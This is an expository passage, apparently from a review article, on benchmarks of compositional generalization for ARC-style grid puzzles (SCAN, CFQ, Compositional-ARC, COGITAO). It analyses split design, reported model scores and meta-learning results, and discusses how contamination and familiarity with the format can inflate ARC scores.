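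SCAN, which Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni published in the same year, does this with language. The system has to translate commands into actions, so "jump twice" becomes JUMP JUMP. A system trained on "jump twice after run" and "run and turn left" should be able to carry out "jump twice and turn left". In one well-known split, "jump" occurs in training only by itself, while verbs such as "walk" and "run" occur in all kinds of commands. The test consists of the longer commands that contain "jump". In another split, the training commands need at most 22 actions and the test commands need 24 or more.

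The "jump" split has a flaw that step 4 is meant to prevent. The system sees "jump" in a single context during training and then in every test item, so a failure may only mean that it learned too little about one word. CFQ, a set of questions paired with database queries that Keysers and colleagues released in 2020, handles this with a measurement. They call the parts *atoms* and the combinations *compounds*, and they compare how common each is in training and in the test:

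```
divergence  =  1 − Σ ( p^a × q^(1−a) )
```

Here p is an item's share of the training set, q is its share of the test set, and the sum runs over the items. The exponent a is 0.5 for atoms and 0.1 for compounds. The divergence is 0 when the two sets contain the items in the same proportions and 1 when they share no items. Keysers and colleagues kept the atom divergence to 0.02 or less, then searched for splits with the highest compound divergence.

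Suppose half of the training tasks are "shift, then turn" and half are "recolour, then flip", while half of the test tasks are "shift, then recolour" and half are "turn, then flip". Each of the four primitives makes up a quarter of the primitives in both sets, so the atom divergence is 1 − 4 × √(0.25 × 0.25) = 0. No pair occurs in both sets, so the compound divergence is 1.

The exponent of 0.1 makes the measure sensitive to test combinations that also appear in training. If a pair makes up half of the test but only 1% of training, it lowers the compound divergence by 0.01^0.1 × 0.5^0.9, or 0.34. With an exponent of 0.5, the reduction would be only 0.07. The smaller exponent makes sense because a combination is no longer new if training includes even a few examples of it.

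### Compositional-ARC

Mondorf and colleagues built Compositional-ARC on grids of 10 by 10 cells. Each grid contains one or two objects, and an object is a group of touching cells of the same colour. There are five transformations, and each comes in two variants:

- a move of one cell, down or to the right
- a quarter turn, clockwise or anticlockwise
- a reflection, horizontal or vertical
- an extension by one cell, upwards or to the left
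- a change of colour, to red or orange

The dataset consists of *episodes*, each with its own three-part rule. One transformation applies to objects of a certain shape, one to objects of a certain colour, and one to any object that shares its grid with a particular second object, called the neighbour. An object that meets more than one of these conditions undergoes the transformation for each condition it meets.

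In this small invented episode, L-shaped objects move down, green objects flip from left to right, and objects with a grey neighbour extend upwards. B stands for blue, G for green, Y for yellow and A for grey.

```
           Shape only    Colour only   Neighbour only   All three

Input      . . . . .     . . . . .     . . . A .        . . . A .
           . B . . .     . . G G .     . . . . A        . . . . A
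           . B B . .     . G G . .     . . . . .        . G . . .
           . . . . .     . . . . .     . Y Y . .        . G G . .
           . . . . .     . . . . .     . . . . .        . . . . .

Output     . . . . .     . . . . .     . . . A .        . . . A .
           . . . . .     . G G . .     . . . . A        . . . . A
           . B . . .     . . G G .     . Y Y . .        . . G . .
           . B B . .     . . . . .     . Y Y . .        . G G . .
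           . . . . .     . . . . .     . . . . .        . G G . .
```

In a real episode, the solver sees twelve demonstration pairs. Six show a single transformation, two for each condition, and six show two transformations at once, two for each pair of conditions. The solver then gets an input like the one in the last column, which meets all three conditions, and must produce the output. The rules change between episodes, so knowing that green objects flipped last time doesn't help. Mondorf and colleagues also made an easier control version in which three demonstrations show all three transformations together, because a system that can't copy a three-part rule from direct examples can't be expected to assemble one from its parts.

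Five transformations can form ten different triples. Mondorf and colleagues randomly chose eight triples (80%) for training and two (20%) for evaluation, which gave 82,908 training episodes and 17,092 evaluation episodes. They divided the evaluation episodes evenly into validation and test sets of 8,546 each. They repeated the random choice three more times to check that the results did not depend on one particular split.

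The validation and test episodes use the same two triples. Mondorf and colleagues chose their model's settings by comparing 25 versions on the validation episodes, so the held-out triples had some influence on the model before the test. The effect is probably small because the model never trained on these triples, but a stricter design would hold out a separate set for validation.

The split also doesn't keep the primitives equally common. Two triples drawn from five transformations either cover all five or leave one out, and leaving one out is twice as likely. It happened in all four splits:

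| Split | Held-out triples | Missing from the test | Share of training episodes that contain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Move + rotation + extension; move + reflection + extension | Colour change | 86% |
| 2 | Rotation + colour + extension; reflection + rotation + colour | Move | 81% |
| 3 | Reflection + rotation + colour; reflection + colour + extension | Move | 84% |
| 4 | Move + rotation + colour; move + rotation + extension | Reflection | 65% |

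In the first split, the CFQ formula gives a divergence of about 0.16 for the primitives, eight times the limit that Keysers and colleagues set. Recolouring is the most common transformation in the split's training set but never appears in the test set. This could make the test somewhat harder or easier than a balanced one, depending on which transformations are hard for the system being tested.

Compositional-ARC's generator accepts an example if the transformed object stays inside the grid and doesn't overlap another object. It doesn't check whether a combined rule gives the same result as a simpler one, the kind of case that Ma and Anand removed. For example, a reflection can leave a symmetric shape unchanged, and the three-part rule then produces the same grid as a two-part rule already shown in the demonstrations.

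### COGITAO

*COGITAO* (Taoudi-Benchekroun, Troyan and colleagues, 2026) resembles Compositional-ARC but is designed to have a much larger space of rules. It provides 28 transformations and 23,000 ready-made objects. Each rule applies an ordered sequence of transformations to every object in the grid. The 28 transformations give 784 possible sequences of two, 21,952 of three and about 17 million of five.

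Every transformation must be able to follow every other, and none may always be equivalent to a combination of the others. Diagonal moves aren't on the list, for instance, because a diagonal move is a move up and a move to the right. The list doesn't fully meet the second requirement, because it has both a horizontal and a vertical mirror, and either one followed by two quarter turns has the same effect on an object as the other. This doesn't affect the published splits, because no experiment uses both mirrors.

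The benchmark has three settings for new combinations, each with five experiments. An experiment uses only three of the 28 transformations.

| Setting | Training | Test |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Single transformations and most pairs | A held-out pair |
| C2 | Most pairs, no single transformations | A held-out pair |
| C3 | Single transformations and all pairs | Sequences of three |

In one experiment, the transformations are cropping an object's bottom edge, rotating the object a quarter turn, and adding a row on top. The test pair is "turn, then crop", while "crop, then turn" stays in training. The two orders give different results because the turn puts a different side of the object at the bottom. In another experiment, the held-out pair is a move up and a quarter turn. These give the same result in either order, so Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues held out both orders.

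Unlike C1 and C2, setting C3 tests models on rules longer than any in training, as in SCAN's length split. Researchers often call the ability to handle longer rules *productivity* to distinguish it from systematic generalization. A separate group of settings keeps the transformation fixed but uses larger grids, more objects or more complicated shapes.

The biggest difference from Compositional-ARC is how the system learns which rule to apply:

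| | Compositional-ARC | COGITAO, settings C1 and C2 |
|---|---|---|
| Grid | 10 by 10, one or two objects | 20 by 20, two objects |
| Transformations in a split | 5 | 3 |
| How the system learns the rule | Twelve demonstration pairs | A code that names the transformations in order |
| Held out | 2 of 10 triples | One pair, in one or both orders |
| Training examples | 82,908 episodes | 100,000 grid pairs |
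| Test examples | 8,546 episodes | 1,000 grid pairs |

COGITAO gives the system a code for the rule, so the system only has to carry out two known operations in an order it hasn't seen. Failures are easier to interpret because a wrong answer can't come from a misread demonstration, but the test leaves out finding the rule, which is the part of ARC that people find hardest.

COGITAO's training data also gives a system little reason to learn how to combine operations. Three transformations make only six ordered pairs of different transformations, and after one or two have been set aside, four or five remain. A network can learn each of these as a separate rule. Compositional-ARC has a stronger incentive, because the meaning of each signal changes in every episode and a system can't get by with a fixed set of memorised rules. (The next section covers how systems do on both.)

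### What is new in a new triple

The number of held-out combinations is a poor measure of how new they are. Five transformations form ten triples and ten pairs, and each pair appears in three triples. For example, a move and an extension can be combined with a rotation, a reflection or a colour change. Holding out two triples removes at most two of the three that contain any given pair, so every pair still appears in at least one training triple.

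In the first split of Compositional-ARC, both held-out triples contain a move and an extension. In training, that pair appears only in the triple with a colour change, while each of the other four test pairs appears in two triples. If the eight training triples were equally common, the CFQ formula would give a divergence of 1 for triples but only about 0.11 for pairs. The demonstrations in each test episode also show the pairs that make up its triple.

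A system that passes can't have memorised the triple, so it must be able to add a third transformation to two it has already seen together. This is systematic generalization, but it doesn't show that the system could combine two transformations it had only seen separately.

A designer could test that with the same five transformations by placing them in a circle in the order move, rotation, reflection, extension, colour change. Training would contain the single transformations and the five pairs of neighbours on the circle, and the test would contain the other five pairs. Each transformation occurs in two training pairs and two test pairs, so the primitives are balanced exactly and the divergence for pairs is 1. However, training can't include any triples, because any three transformations on the circle include at least one held-out pair. Five pairs may also be too few for a system to learn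 from, a problem COGITAO shares.

A large test set can also make a score look more reliable than it is. With 8,546 test episodes, the score on two particular triples is precise, with a standard error of at most about half a percentage point, but it is evidence about only those two triples. If one of them happens to be easy, the score will be high however many episodes there are. The four splits together hold out six different triples, so the spread of scores across them is a better guide to the uncertainty than the number of episodes.

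These tests assume that the designer knows what the system has trained on. A small network that starts from random weights has trained only on the designer's training set, so any combination left out of that set is new to it. A commercial language model may have trained on thousands of grids in which an object moves and turns, and on code that does the same, so if it solves a held-out combination, it may have learned that combination elsewhere. Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues make this point about their own tests of such models, which they offer only as a reference. A failure is easier to interpret, provided the model can carry out the same combination when the demonstrations show it directly.

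## How systems do on unseen rule combinations

Most systems do very badly on these splits, including some that did well on ARC itself. Mondorf and colleagues tested several of them on Compositional-ARC under two conditions. In one, the system saw three examples of the exact three-part transformation that it had to apply to a new grid. In the other, it saw the twelve examples from the previous section, which show the parts singly and in pairs but never all three together. The table gives exact-match accuracy on the test episodes of the main split:

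| System | Three examples of the whole | Twelve examples of the parts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 22.28% | 0.99% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 30.08% | 2.66% |
| o3-mini, low reasoning effort | 64.04% | 0.53% |
| ARChitects' smaller model (3 billion parameters) | 85.85% | 0.87% |
| The same, with test-time training | not run | 73.70% |
| ARChitects' larger model (8 billion parameters) | 95.71% | 0.70% |
| The same, with test-time training | not run | 78.20% |
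| Mondorf and colleagues' network (5.7 million parameters) | 99.92% | 78.26% |

The ARChitects' models won the 2024 ARC Prize contest. The larger model got 96% of the grids right when it was shown the whole transformation and less than 1% when it had to put it together from its parts. Of the three general-purpose models, o3-mini did best in the three-example condition and worst in the twelve-example condition.

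These general-purpose models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are now out of date. Mondorf and colleagues also ran o3-mini at its lowest reasoning effort to save money.

### Is the comparison fair?

In the prompt for the twelve-example condition, Mondorf and colleagues explain that an object with the right colour and the right shape undergoes both transformations, and they ask the model to "further combine the transformations displayed in the provided examples". So a failure to realise that the rules combine doesn't explain why models fail this condition.

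The same prompt, however, asks only for the final grid, so GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash had to answer without working through intermediate steps, which is a severe handicap on a three-step problem. o3-mini reasons before it answers, but only briefly at low effort.

In the twelve-example condition, the system has to work out which feature triggers which change as well as combine the changes. In the three-example condition, it can ignore the triggers because every example shows the same change. Every query contains all three triggers, so the scores don't show whether a model had worked out the individual rules.

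The wrong answers give some evidence of whether the models failed to combine the rules or failed to find them. Without test-time training, 53% of the larger ARChitects model's errors were grids with only one of the three transformations applied, and another 29% had two. That model usually found part of the rule and stopped there, which looks like a failure to combine. For GPT-4o, 79% of the errors were shapes that matched none of the parts, so it may never have found the single rules.

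Mondorf and colleagues also report that nearly all the models predicted object colours almost perfectly. This is weak evidence of understanding, because neither held-out combination in the main split includes a colour change, so the models only had to keep each object's original colour.

### Does training on the episode's own examples count?

Test-time training raised the larger ARChitects model's score from 0.70% to 78.20%. Mondorf and colleagues report fine-tuning the model on the test set's study examples, repeated 48 times with augmentation. The 8,546 episodes had twelve examples each, or about 103,000 different grid pairs, all built from the parts of the two held-out combinations.

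None of those pairs shows three transformations together, so the model still had to generalize from pairs to triples. The examples are also part of the task, as they were for HRM. (Mondorf and colleagues did not use test-time training in the three-example condition, where the examples show the held-out combination itself.) But the score no longer measures how well a model combines rules on the spot in an unfamiliar kind of puzzle. The model tested that way scored 0.70%.

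After test-time training, 72% of the larger model's wrong answers and 67% of the smaller one's were grids with only two of the three transformations applied.

### Meta-learning for compositionality

Mondorf and colleagues trained their own network from random weights, and it matched the ARChitects model with less than a thousandth of the parameters. They used *meta-learning for compositionality*, a method that Lake and Baroni, who also made SCAN, published in *Nature* in 2023. Lake and Baroni used invented languages. For example, if "dax" means a green circle, "dax fep" three green circles and "zup" a red circle, then "zup fep" should mean three red circles. Each training episode has its own language, so memorising what "fep" means in one episode doesn't help in the others.

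For grids, the training works like this:

1. Draw a three-part rule for the episode, like the one in the previous section's example.
2. Generate the twelve examples of the parts, and ten queries that meet all three conditions.
3. Cut every grid into patches of 2 by 2 cells, and join the patches of the twelve examples and one query input into a single sequence. This makes 25 grids, or 625 patches.
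4. Have the network predict the output grid for the query, and also reproduce the output grids of the examples, which it can see.
5. Adjust the weights to reduce the errors, and move on to an episode with a different rule.

At test time, the network reads a new sequence and answers with its weights fixed. This is unusual for meta-learning (training a system to learn). In a common version, the network keeps adjusting its weights on the examples of each new task. Goodale and Mascarenhas (2026), in *Fodor and Pylyshyn's Systematicity Challenge Still Stands*, suggest that Lake and Baroni's method is better described as pretraining.

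Mondorf and colleagues repeated the experiment on three other splits, and the small network averaged 86.73% over all four. It scored 78.26% on the main split, so its average on the other three must be about 89.6%. The comparison with the language models used the main split, which was therefore harder than average for the small network and possibly for the language models too. On a version of the dataset with more directions, distances and colours, the network scored 88.10%.

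They also removed parts of the method one at a time, with these average results over the four splits:

| Removed | Accuracy | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 86.73% | 6.03 |
| The task of reproducing the example outputs | 69.05% | 9.23 |
| Examples of single transformations | 75.27% | 12.95 |
| Examples of pairs | 21.01% | 19.07 |

The last row matters most. Without the pairs, the network has to combine three transformations that it has only seen separately in the episode, and it usually fails. The standard deviation is almost as large as the average, so the network probably did much better on some splits than on others.

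Mondorf and colleagues think that going straight from one transformation to three is harder than adding a third to a pair. Pairs may also provide information that examples of single transformations lack, because order can matter and only an example with both transformations shows which comes first. If the order follows the same convention in every episode, the network could learn it during training, so the missing information would explain only part of the fall.

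### New fillings in a familiar frame

The network may instead depend on combinations it has practised. Willkomm, Woydt and colleagues (2026), in *Recombination without composition leads to systematic limits of meta-learned neural networks*, take the fall to 21% as a sign of this. In their own experiments, which use Lake and Baroni's invented languages, a network they trained by the same method got 95.2% of new queries right.

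In one test, Willkomm and colleagues gave the network examples of two function words, one that swaps the expressions on either side of it and one that leaves them in order. The network reproduced every example and answered chains of three swaps perfectly. But when the chain was swap, keep, swap, it got none right, and about 80% of its answers were what three swaps would have produced. When the same queries were split into an inner and an outer part and the network was asked for each separately, it got both right 98.8% of the time, so it could do the steps separately but not together.

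Goodale and Mascarenhas tested a network that Lake and Baroni had released and found similar gaps. It could learn a word meaning "repeat this n times" when n was between two and eight, the range in its training, but not when n was one or nine. When they retrained a network without any rules of length four, it couldn't reliably learn those rules, although its training included shorter and longer ones. They also tried 100 random queries in one language, changing only which word stood for which colour. The network answered 51 of them correctly under every assignment and 25 under none.

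Lake and Baroni had presented their method as an answer to a 1988 challenge from Jerry Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn. Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that anyone who understands "John saw Mary" also understands "Mary saw John", and that nothing about a neural network guarantees this. Both critical papers conclude that the challenge has not been met. Goodale and Mascarenhas add that good performance alone could never meet it, because the challenge was to explain why such abilities occur together.

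Neither team tested the grid network. Willkomm and colleagues write that the evidence in all this work is accuracy on episodes from the training distribution, which is not entirely fair to the grid network, because Mondorf and colleagues held out whole combinations. But each held-out combination has the same form as the training ones, with three triggers, three transformations and one object that undergoes all of them. In the invented languages, a network scored 95% when a new rule joined familiar components in a new pairing, which is a similar kind of novelty. It and a second type of network scored only 13% to 45% when the rule changed a property that had been constant throughout training, such as the position of the function word. The 78% and 87% on Compositional-ARC are therefore consistent with the network having learned to combine rules in general or only in the form used in training.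 An object that meets four conditions would be a better test.

### COGITAO

On COGITAO, networks that train from scratch fail almost completely. Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues trained four designs with about a million parameters each. The table gives exact-match accuracy on new grids, for the setting that holds out a pair (C1) and the one that holds out sequences of three (C3):

| Design | C1, known rules | C1, unseen pair | C3, known rules | C3, sequences of three |
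|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 16.5% | 0.0% | 29.4% | 4.0% |
| Transformer adapted to grids | 59.8% | 0.0% | 63.3% | 8.3% |
| Transformer that repeats its layers | 81.0% | 0.1% | 82.0% | 7.2% |
| Diffusion language model | 44.9% | 0.0% | 84.1% | 7.8% |

The four network designs scored between 79% and 90% when the rule was the same as in training but the test grids had three or four objects instead of one or two. When the rule combination was new, they tended to apply a transformation from training, for example moving an object right when the code specified a move up. Larger networks and longer training made little difference.

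Taoudi-Benchekroun and colleagues also tried commercial language models, giving each five worked examples and one new grid. In half of the prompts the rule had descriptive names such as "translate_up", and in the other half only codes such as "t1". These are the numbers of correct grids out of 50 for the two strongest models:

| Examples in the prompt | Rule to apply | Gemini 3 Pro, names | Gemini 3 Pro, codes | o3, names | o3, codes |
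|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singles and pairs | A pair from the examples | 39 | 28 | 19 | 13 |
| Singles and pairs | An unseen pair | 14 | 18 | 4 | 8 |
| Pairs only | A pair from the examples | 35 | 27 | 18 | 20 |
| Pairs only | An unseen pair | 11 | 4 (of 49) | 0 | 1 |
| Singles and pairs | A sequence of three | 24 | 15 | 6 | 13 |

When the rules had names, Gemini 3 Pro scored 78% on pairs of rules it had just seen and 28% on new pairs. That drop is far too large to be chance, even with only 50 prompts per condition. The model did worse on new pairs even though the names spelled out what to do, so that it mostly had to carry out two operations in order.

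Still, Gemini 3 Pro did not fail as completely as the small networks, which got almost nothing right. With names, it also did better on sequences of three than on unseen pairs, which is odd if new combinations are the cause of its errors, but with codes it did not. It got 39 out of 50 familiar pairs right, so it often made mistakes even when it had an example of the rule.

Gemini 3 Pro, released in late 2025, is the newest model in either study. Neither study includes the models and coding agents that scored 85% to 91% on ARC-AGI-2 in 2026. Because ARC scores have risen so much since then, the language-model rows above are likely out of date.

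### Building the program one step at a time

Ouellette compared five methods on the small experiment from the previous section, with its 14 training tasks and 7 held-out ones. Unlike the twelve-example condition of Compositional-ARC, the examples here show the new combination itself, and the difficulty is that no training task had it. Each method had three minutes per puzzle. The scores are medians over five runs:

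| Method | Held-out tasks solved |
|---|---|
| GridCoder 2: search, with each step's result fed back to the network | 80% |
| GridCoder: search, without intermediate results | 43% |
| GridCoder 2's network without the search | 10% |
| A language model (GPT-4.1 mini) that evolves Python programs | 14% |
| Test-time training, from random weights | 10% |

The winning method, Ouellette's own, is *execution-guided program synthesis*. A small network takes the current and target grids as input and proposes the next instruction from a list of 34 basic operations. The computer runs that instruction and adds the result to the network's input for the next proposal. The search keeps a queue of unfinished programs, always extends the most probable one, and stops when a program's output equals the targets.

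This probably explains why the network had relatively little trouble with new combinations. For example, one held-out task shifts the picture right and turns it green. Once a few instructions have recoloured the grid, only a plain shift to the right remains, which is one of the 14 training tasks. The network therefore only has to represent the next piece of the combination at each point.

Some of GridCoder 2's programs were shorter than Ouellette's own. For one puzzle, it flipped the grid and shifted it right, but skipped the instructions that blank out the left column, because that column was already empty. Ouellette counts this as an innovation. But the program would fail on a grid where that column wasn't empty, so it fits the examples without being the intended rule.

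For the test-time training method, Ouellette took the system that came second in the 2024 ARC Prize contest, discarded the language model's pretrained weights and removed the augmentations that recreate held-out tasks. Putting these back shows where its strength came from:

| Pretrained weights | All augmentations | Test-time training | Held-out tasks solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | 90% |
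| Yes | Yes | No | 50% |
| No | Yes | Yes | 36% |
| No | No | Yes | 10% |

Ouellette concludes that test-time training mainly brings out what the model already learned in pretraining, and finds no evidence that the model learns new kinds of task at test time. The first claim is well supported. Pretraining made a large difference even on the two held-out tasks that combine three operations, where augmentation without pretraining scored 0% and 10%. However, Ouellette didn't run the pretrained model without the extra augmentations, so the 90% may be partly inflated. The claim also fits Mondorf and colleagues' result, because the ARChitects' models had already been pretrained and trained extensively on ARC-style tasks when test-time training raised their scores to nearly 80%.

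The second half is less certain. A language model with half a billion parameters, trained from random weights on only 14 rules, may not have had enough to learn from. Mondorf and colleagues' much smaller network also started from random weights, but it trained on tens of thousands of different rules and averaged 98.78% on unseen triples when three examples showed the whole transformation.

### What separates the methods that succeed

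Variety of rules in training seems to matter more than the number of grids. COGITAO's networks were trained on 100,000 grid pairs but only a handful of rules, and they almost never got a new combination right. In a smaller version of the same test, Mondorf and colleagues trained their model on 1,260 grid pairs whose rules never changed. It got over 99% of the training pairs right and none of the 20 test grids. They attribute the failure to the fixed rules, but the training set was also tiny, so the COGITAO result is better evidence.

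Training on varied rules isn't enough for a system to handle unseen combinations. Capone trained a pair of networks on 30 single operations, 639 pairs and 600 triples, with a new rule in each episode. One network received the examples and sent a message of eight invented symbols to the other, which had to apply the rule to a new grid. The best version with symbols got 72.3% on single operations but only 19.1% on the 100 truly new triples. Replacing the symbols with a much richer signal gave 19.2%, so the limited message was not the main obstacle. Carrying out three operations in sequence, each with a 72.3% chance of success, would have given about 38%, but Capone found no evidence that the second network worked this way.

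GridCoder 2 is designed to work step by step. The computer carries out each operation exactly and passes the result back to the network. Ouellette's comparison suggests that this helps a lot, since the older GridCoder searched without intermediate results and solved about half as many tasks. The older system also used a different list of operations, which may account for some of the gap. Feedback doesn't help much when the proposals are poor. The language model that evolved Python programs also received their output, but it solved only the one held-out task that needed a single shift.

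Performance also depends on how far a system has to go beyond its examples. On Compositional-ARC, the small network lost most of its success when examples of paired transformations were withheld. No method in these studies reliably gets from single transformations to a new three-part combination without either practice on pairs or an outside program that runs the steps.

The outside program is also limited because someone has to supply its operations. Ouellette extended GridCoder 2's list to 45 operations and tried it on the 1,000 public training tasks of ARC-AGI-2. The list could express solutions to at most 18 of the tasks, and GridCoder 2 solved 15.

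## High scores that come from familiarity with the dataset

Nobody outside the developers knows what the large models with high ARC scores were trained on, and the public ARC tasks have been on the internet since 2019. A large model may solve a hidden task because it is good at working out new rules, or because it was trained on so many similar puzzles that the task is largely familiar.

Familiarity can raise a score in several ways. The training data may be contaminated with the test tasks or close variants of them. It may contain so many ARC-style rules that it covers most of what a puzzle author would think of. The developers may also have fitted their system to regularities in the format, such as colours usually being interchangeable.

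### Colour names that were not in the prompt

The best-known sign of familiarity comes from ARC Prize's tests of Gemini 3 in late 2025. The test software sends each task as lists of integers and doesn't mention ARC or colours. Yet Gemini 3 Deep Think's reasoning included "Target is Green (3). Pattern is Magenta (6) Solid." ARC's own viewer uses those colours for 3 and 6. Chollet and colleagues conclude that ARC data is well represented in the model, since it could recognise the puzzles from their format alone.

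This inference seems right. The colour code is arbitrary, and a model using another convention would probably have got it wrong (in computer terminals' numbering, 3 is yellow and 6 is cyan). But the code also appears in the public viewer and in the source code of many solvers, so a model can learn it without seeing a hidden task. The evidence shows that Gemini 3 had learned from the public material, which is a much weaker claim than that it had learned from the hidden test.

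Such knowledge is not unusual, and it is sometimes deliberate. The prompt in Land's solver opens with a statement that the model is solving an ARC task. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, 2026) mentions reports that Claude Opus 4.6, like o3, was trained on the ARC-AGI-1 training tasks.

It is harder to say how much having the tasks online helps models. Early language models gained little from it. *Don't throw the baby out with the bathwater* (2025), by Jack Cole and Mohammad Osman of the MindsAI team, cites an experiment in which GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 received whole tasks as text and reached 10.6% on the combined public data, although the answers had been online for years. Later models do far better on the same tasks but still don't simply reproduce the answers. In PotARCin, three leading commercial models got 84% to 89% of the public ARC-AGI-1 training tasks right in one attempt, mostly at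 low reasoning effort, and a model that had stored the answers should have done better.

Deep Think's progress also suggests this. Its preview version scored 45.1% on the ARC-AGI-2 semi-private set, and Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* reports 84.6% for an updated version. If the preview version had already learned the colour code, the code can't explain the gain of about 40 points, but extra training on ARC-like puzzles between the two versions could.

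### Overfitting without seeing the test

In ordinary overfitting, a model memorises particular training items and fails on new ones, so a hidden test set reveals the problem. Chollet and colleagues argue that reasoning models can overfit in a way that a hidden set doesn't reveal, which they call *knowledge overfitting*. A reasoning model can adapt what it knows to tasks that differ somewhat from those it trained on. If the hidden and public tasks come from the same source, and the model has trained on a lot of material from that source, most hidden tasks will be similar enough for it to adapt. The model then scores well on tasks it has never seen, but would do worse on equally hard tasks from another source.

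It is unclear whether commercial developers have deliberately trained models on ARC-style puzzles, but contest teams do so openly. NVIDIA researchers built NVARC and trained its model on 3.26 million augmented samples. In an article, NVIDIA credits synthetic data, test-time training and disciplined engineering for NVARC's performance, and also describes ARC tasks as immune to memorisation. Both claims can be true, because a model can train on millions of invented puzzles without memorising the hidden ones.

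No training set, even one with a few million puzzles, will include every possible rule. But it may not need to, since puzzle designers choose rules that people find natural, and a solver that can adapt only needs to have practised on similar ones. *Rules, Traces and Routing Statistics* (Nguyen and Trinh, 2026) counts the programs in several families of rules. One of the simplest families picks an object in the grid, applies one operation to its shape and draws the result. It contains 129,600 programs, and adding one or two further operations brings the number to 88.4 million. Many are duplicates. When Nguyen and Trinh compared what 89,600 candidate programs from several families did on a fixed set of test grids, only 37,102 passed as valid and distinct.

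Nguyen and Trinh also tested directly whether more coverage helps. They built 95,993 tasks from 12,000 rules that all behaved differently. The examples in each task had to rule out the most similar competing rules and defeat 12 simple shortcuts, such as copying the input. They then continued training NVARC's released model and ran it on the 120 semi-private tasks of ARC-AGI-2:

| Further training | Semi-private score |
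|---|---|
| None | 28.96% |
| 1,920 records of real ARC tasks | 31.72% |
| The same, with better use of the contest hardware | 33.06% |
| Real tasks plus all 95,993 synthetic ones | 28.61% |

The synthetic tasks did not raise the score, but a much smaller number of real tasks raised it by about three points. Scores from identical runs vary with a standard deviation of about two points, so the gain is small but probably not due to chance alone.

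This counts against the idea that adding more rules is enough to raise a score. It is weaker evidence against coverage in general. The model had already trained on NVARC's synthetic puzzles, so the easy gains may have been gone, and the new tasks don't look much like ARC. Their median input has 750 cells, compared with 361 in the public evaluation set, and the output has the same shape as the input in 10% of pairs, compared with 70%. The real tasks included the public evaluation set, whose tasks are the most similar published ones to the hidden tasks. So the results fit the knowledge-overfitting explanation quite well, if resemblance to ARC is what matters. They also fit the simpler explanation that real tasks are better training material.

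The public training tasks are meant to show solvers all the Core Knowledge they will need, and Vakde notes that every concept in the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation set also occurs in the training set. Familiarity with concepts like symmetry or containment is therefore part of the design. Familiarity becomes a problem for the benchmark when it extends to the particular ways the task designers like to combine those concepts.

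### Tuning to the format

The augmentation and voting that most contest systems use work because the developer knows that an ARC rule nearly always still holds when the colours change, and that rotating a task gives another valid task. Rotating images of handwritten digits would mislabel some of them, since a 6 turned upside down looks like a 9.

A defender of augmentation can reply that people make the same assumptions. Someone who sees a red square move right doesn't conclude that only red squares move. The regularity is real, and a system that doesn't know it has to be taught it somehow. Under Chollet's formula, augmentation adds to a system's prior knowledge, so the system gets less credit for a given score, but the score is still genuine.

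Other tuning has more to do with the contest than with the puzzles. Nguyen and Trinh raised the score of Qwen3.8-27B, an open reasoning model, from 26.81% to 44.03%. Most of the gain came from capping the model's thinking time, scheduling one long attempt per input before any second attempt, and having the model write a program to check its answer. ARC Prize had measured 42.36% for the unmodified model with no time limit, so the 17-point gain on the leaderboard mostly recovered what the model could already do.

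They went further with the larger Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a *mixture-of-experts* model, in which each layer has many separate blocks and each token passes through only a few. To save memory, they cut the number of blocks per layer from 512 to 296, choosing which to drop partly by how rarely the model used them on ARC training tasks. The resulting model, which is partly specific to ARC, scored 56.67%.

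Practice on the format can also help with unfamiliar rules. In Continual-ARC, every wrong answer and every demonstration a system requests counts against a budget. Lenton and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3.5-9B, to imitate a stronger one over 200 puzzles drawn from 25 rules. On 100 tasks with new rules, the trained model used 29% less of this budget than the untrained one. A version that stored a working program for each rule used much less of the budget when the same rules came back, but had no measurable advantage on new ones. So the trained model's gain came from something more general than the 25 rules. The experiment doesn't show whether this was better reasoning or just better habits in working with the test software, such as knowing when to request another demonstration.

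### What the gap between public and hidden scores can detect

The usual check for overfitting compares a system's scores on the public and semi-private sets. On ARC-AGI-2, Land's solver scored 76.11% on the public set and 72.9% on the semi-private set. The gap was within sampling error, although Land had tuned the final configuration on the public set. The solver's 94.5% on the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-1 is a blind test of Land's design choices, since Land had not used ARC-AGI-1 during development, but the commercial models inside the solver may well have trained on the public ARC-AGI-1 tasks, so the score is not a blind test of those models.

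Gaps between public and semi-private scores tend to be larger on ARC-AGI-1. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) reports that the company Poetiq observed many language models doing significantly worse on the semi-private set than on the public one. The article suggests contamination as the likely cause. Contamination probably contributes, but the two sets also differ in difficulty.

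A small gap between public and hidden scores doesn't show whether there is knowledge overfitting. If a model has practised on a million puzzles in the style of ARC, this helps as much on the hidden tasks as on the public ones. Comparing the two scores can therefore detect a system that has learned the specific public tasks, but not one that has become familiar with this style of puzzle.

There is also a gap between the semi-private scores that teams see during a contest and the private scores that decide it. NVARC reported 27.64% on hidden tasks in 2025, apparently its leaderboard score, and got 24.03% on the private set. ARC Prize's write-up of that contest gives 15.42% for MindsAI, whose private score was 12.64%. Choosing the best of several runs can explain drops of this size without a leak. If identical runs vary with a standard deviation of two points, the best of five will average more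 than two points above the system's true level, and the best of twenty nearly four. Nguyen and Trinh's five runs of their best grid model averaged 33.06%, with a best of 34.86%. A team that watches the leaderboard and keeps its best run will usually see its score fall on the private set, which is scored only once.

### Swapping the symbols

Another way to look for familiarity is to change the surface of a task and leave its rule alone. Here is the test input of the quarter-turn task from the first section, as a model normally receives it and in two disguises:

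```
Original      Digits shuffled      Other symbols
0 4 4         7 2 2                k m m
0 0 0         7 7 7                k k k
1 0 0         5 7 7                p k k
```

If the demonstrations are rewritten to match, a quarter turn solves all three. A person looking at coloured squares would barely notice the change. A model that relies on having seen ARC grids might do worse, because 0 no longer represents the background.

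Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) replaced the digits that encode the public ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 tasks with other symbols. GPT-5.2 then scored substantially lower, which they interpret as a sign that it had overfit to the number encoding.

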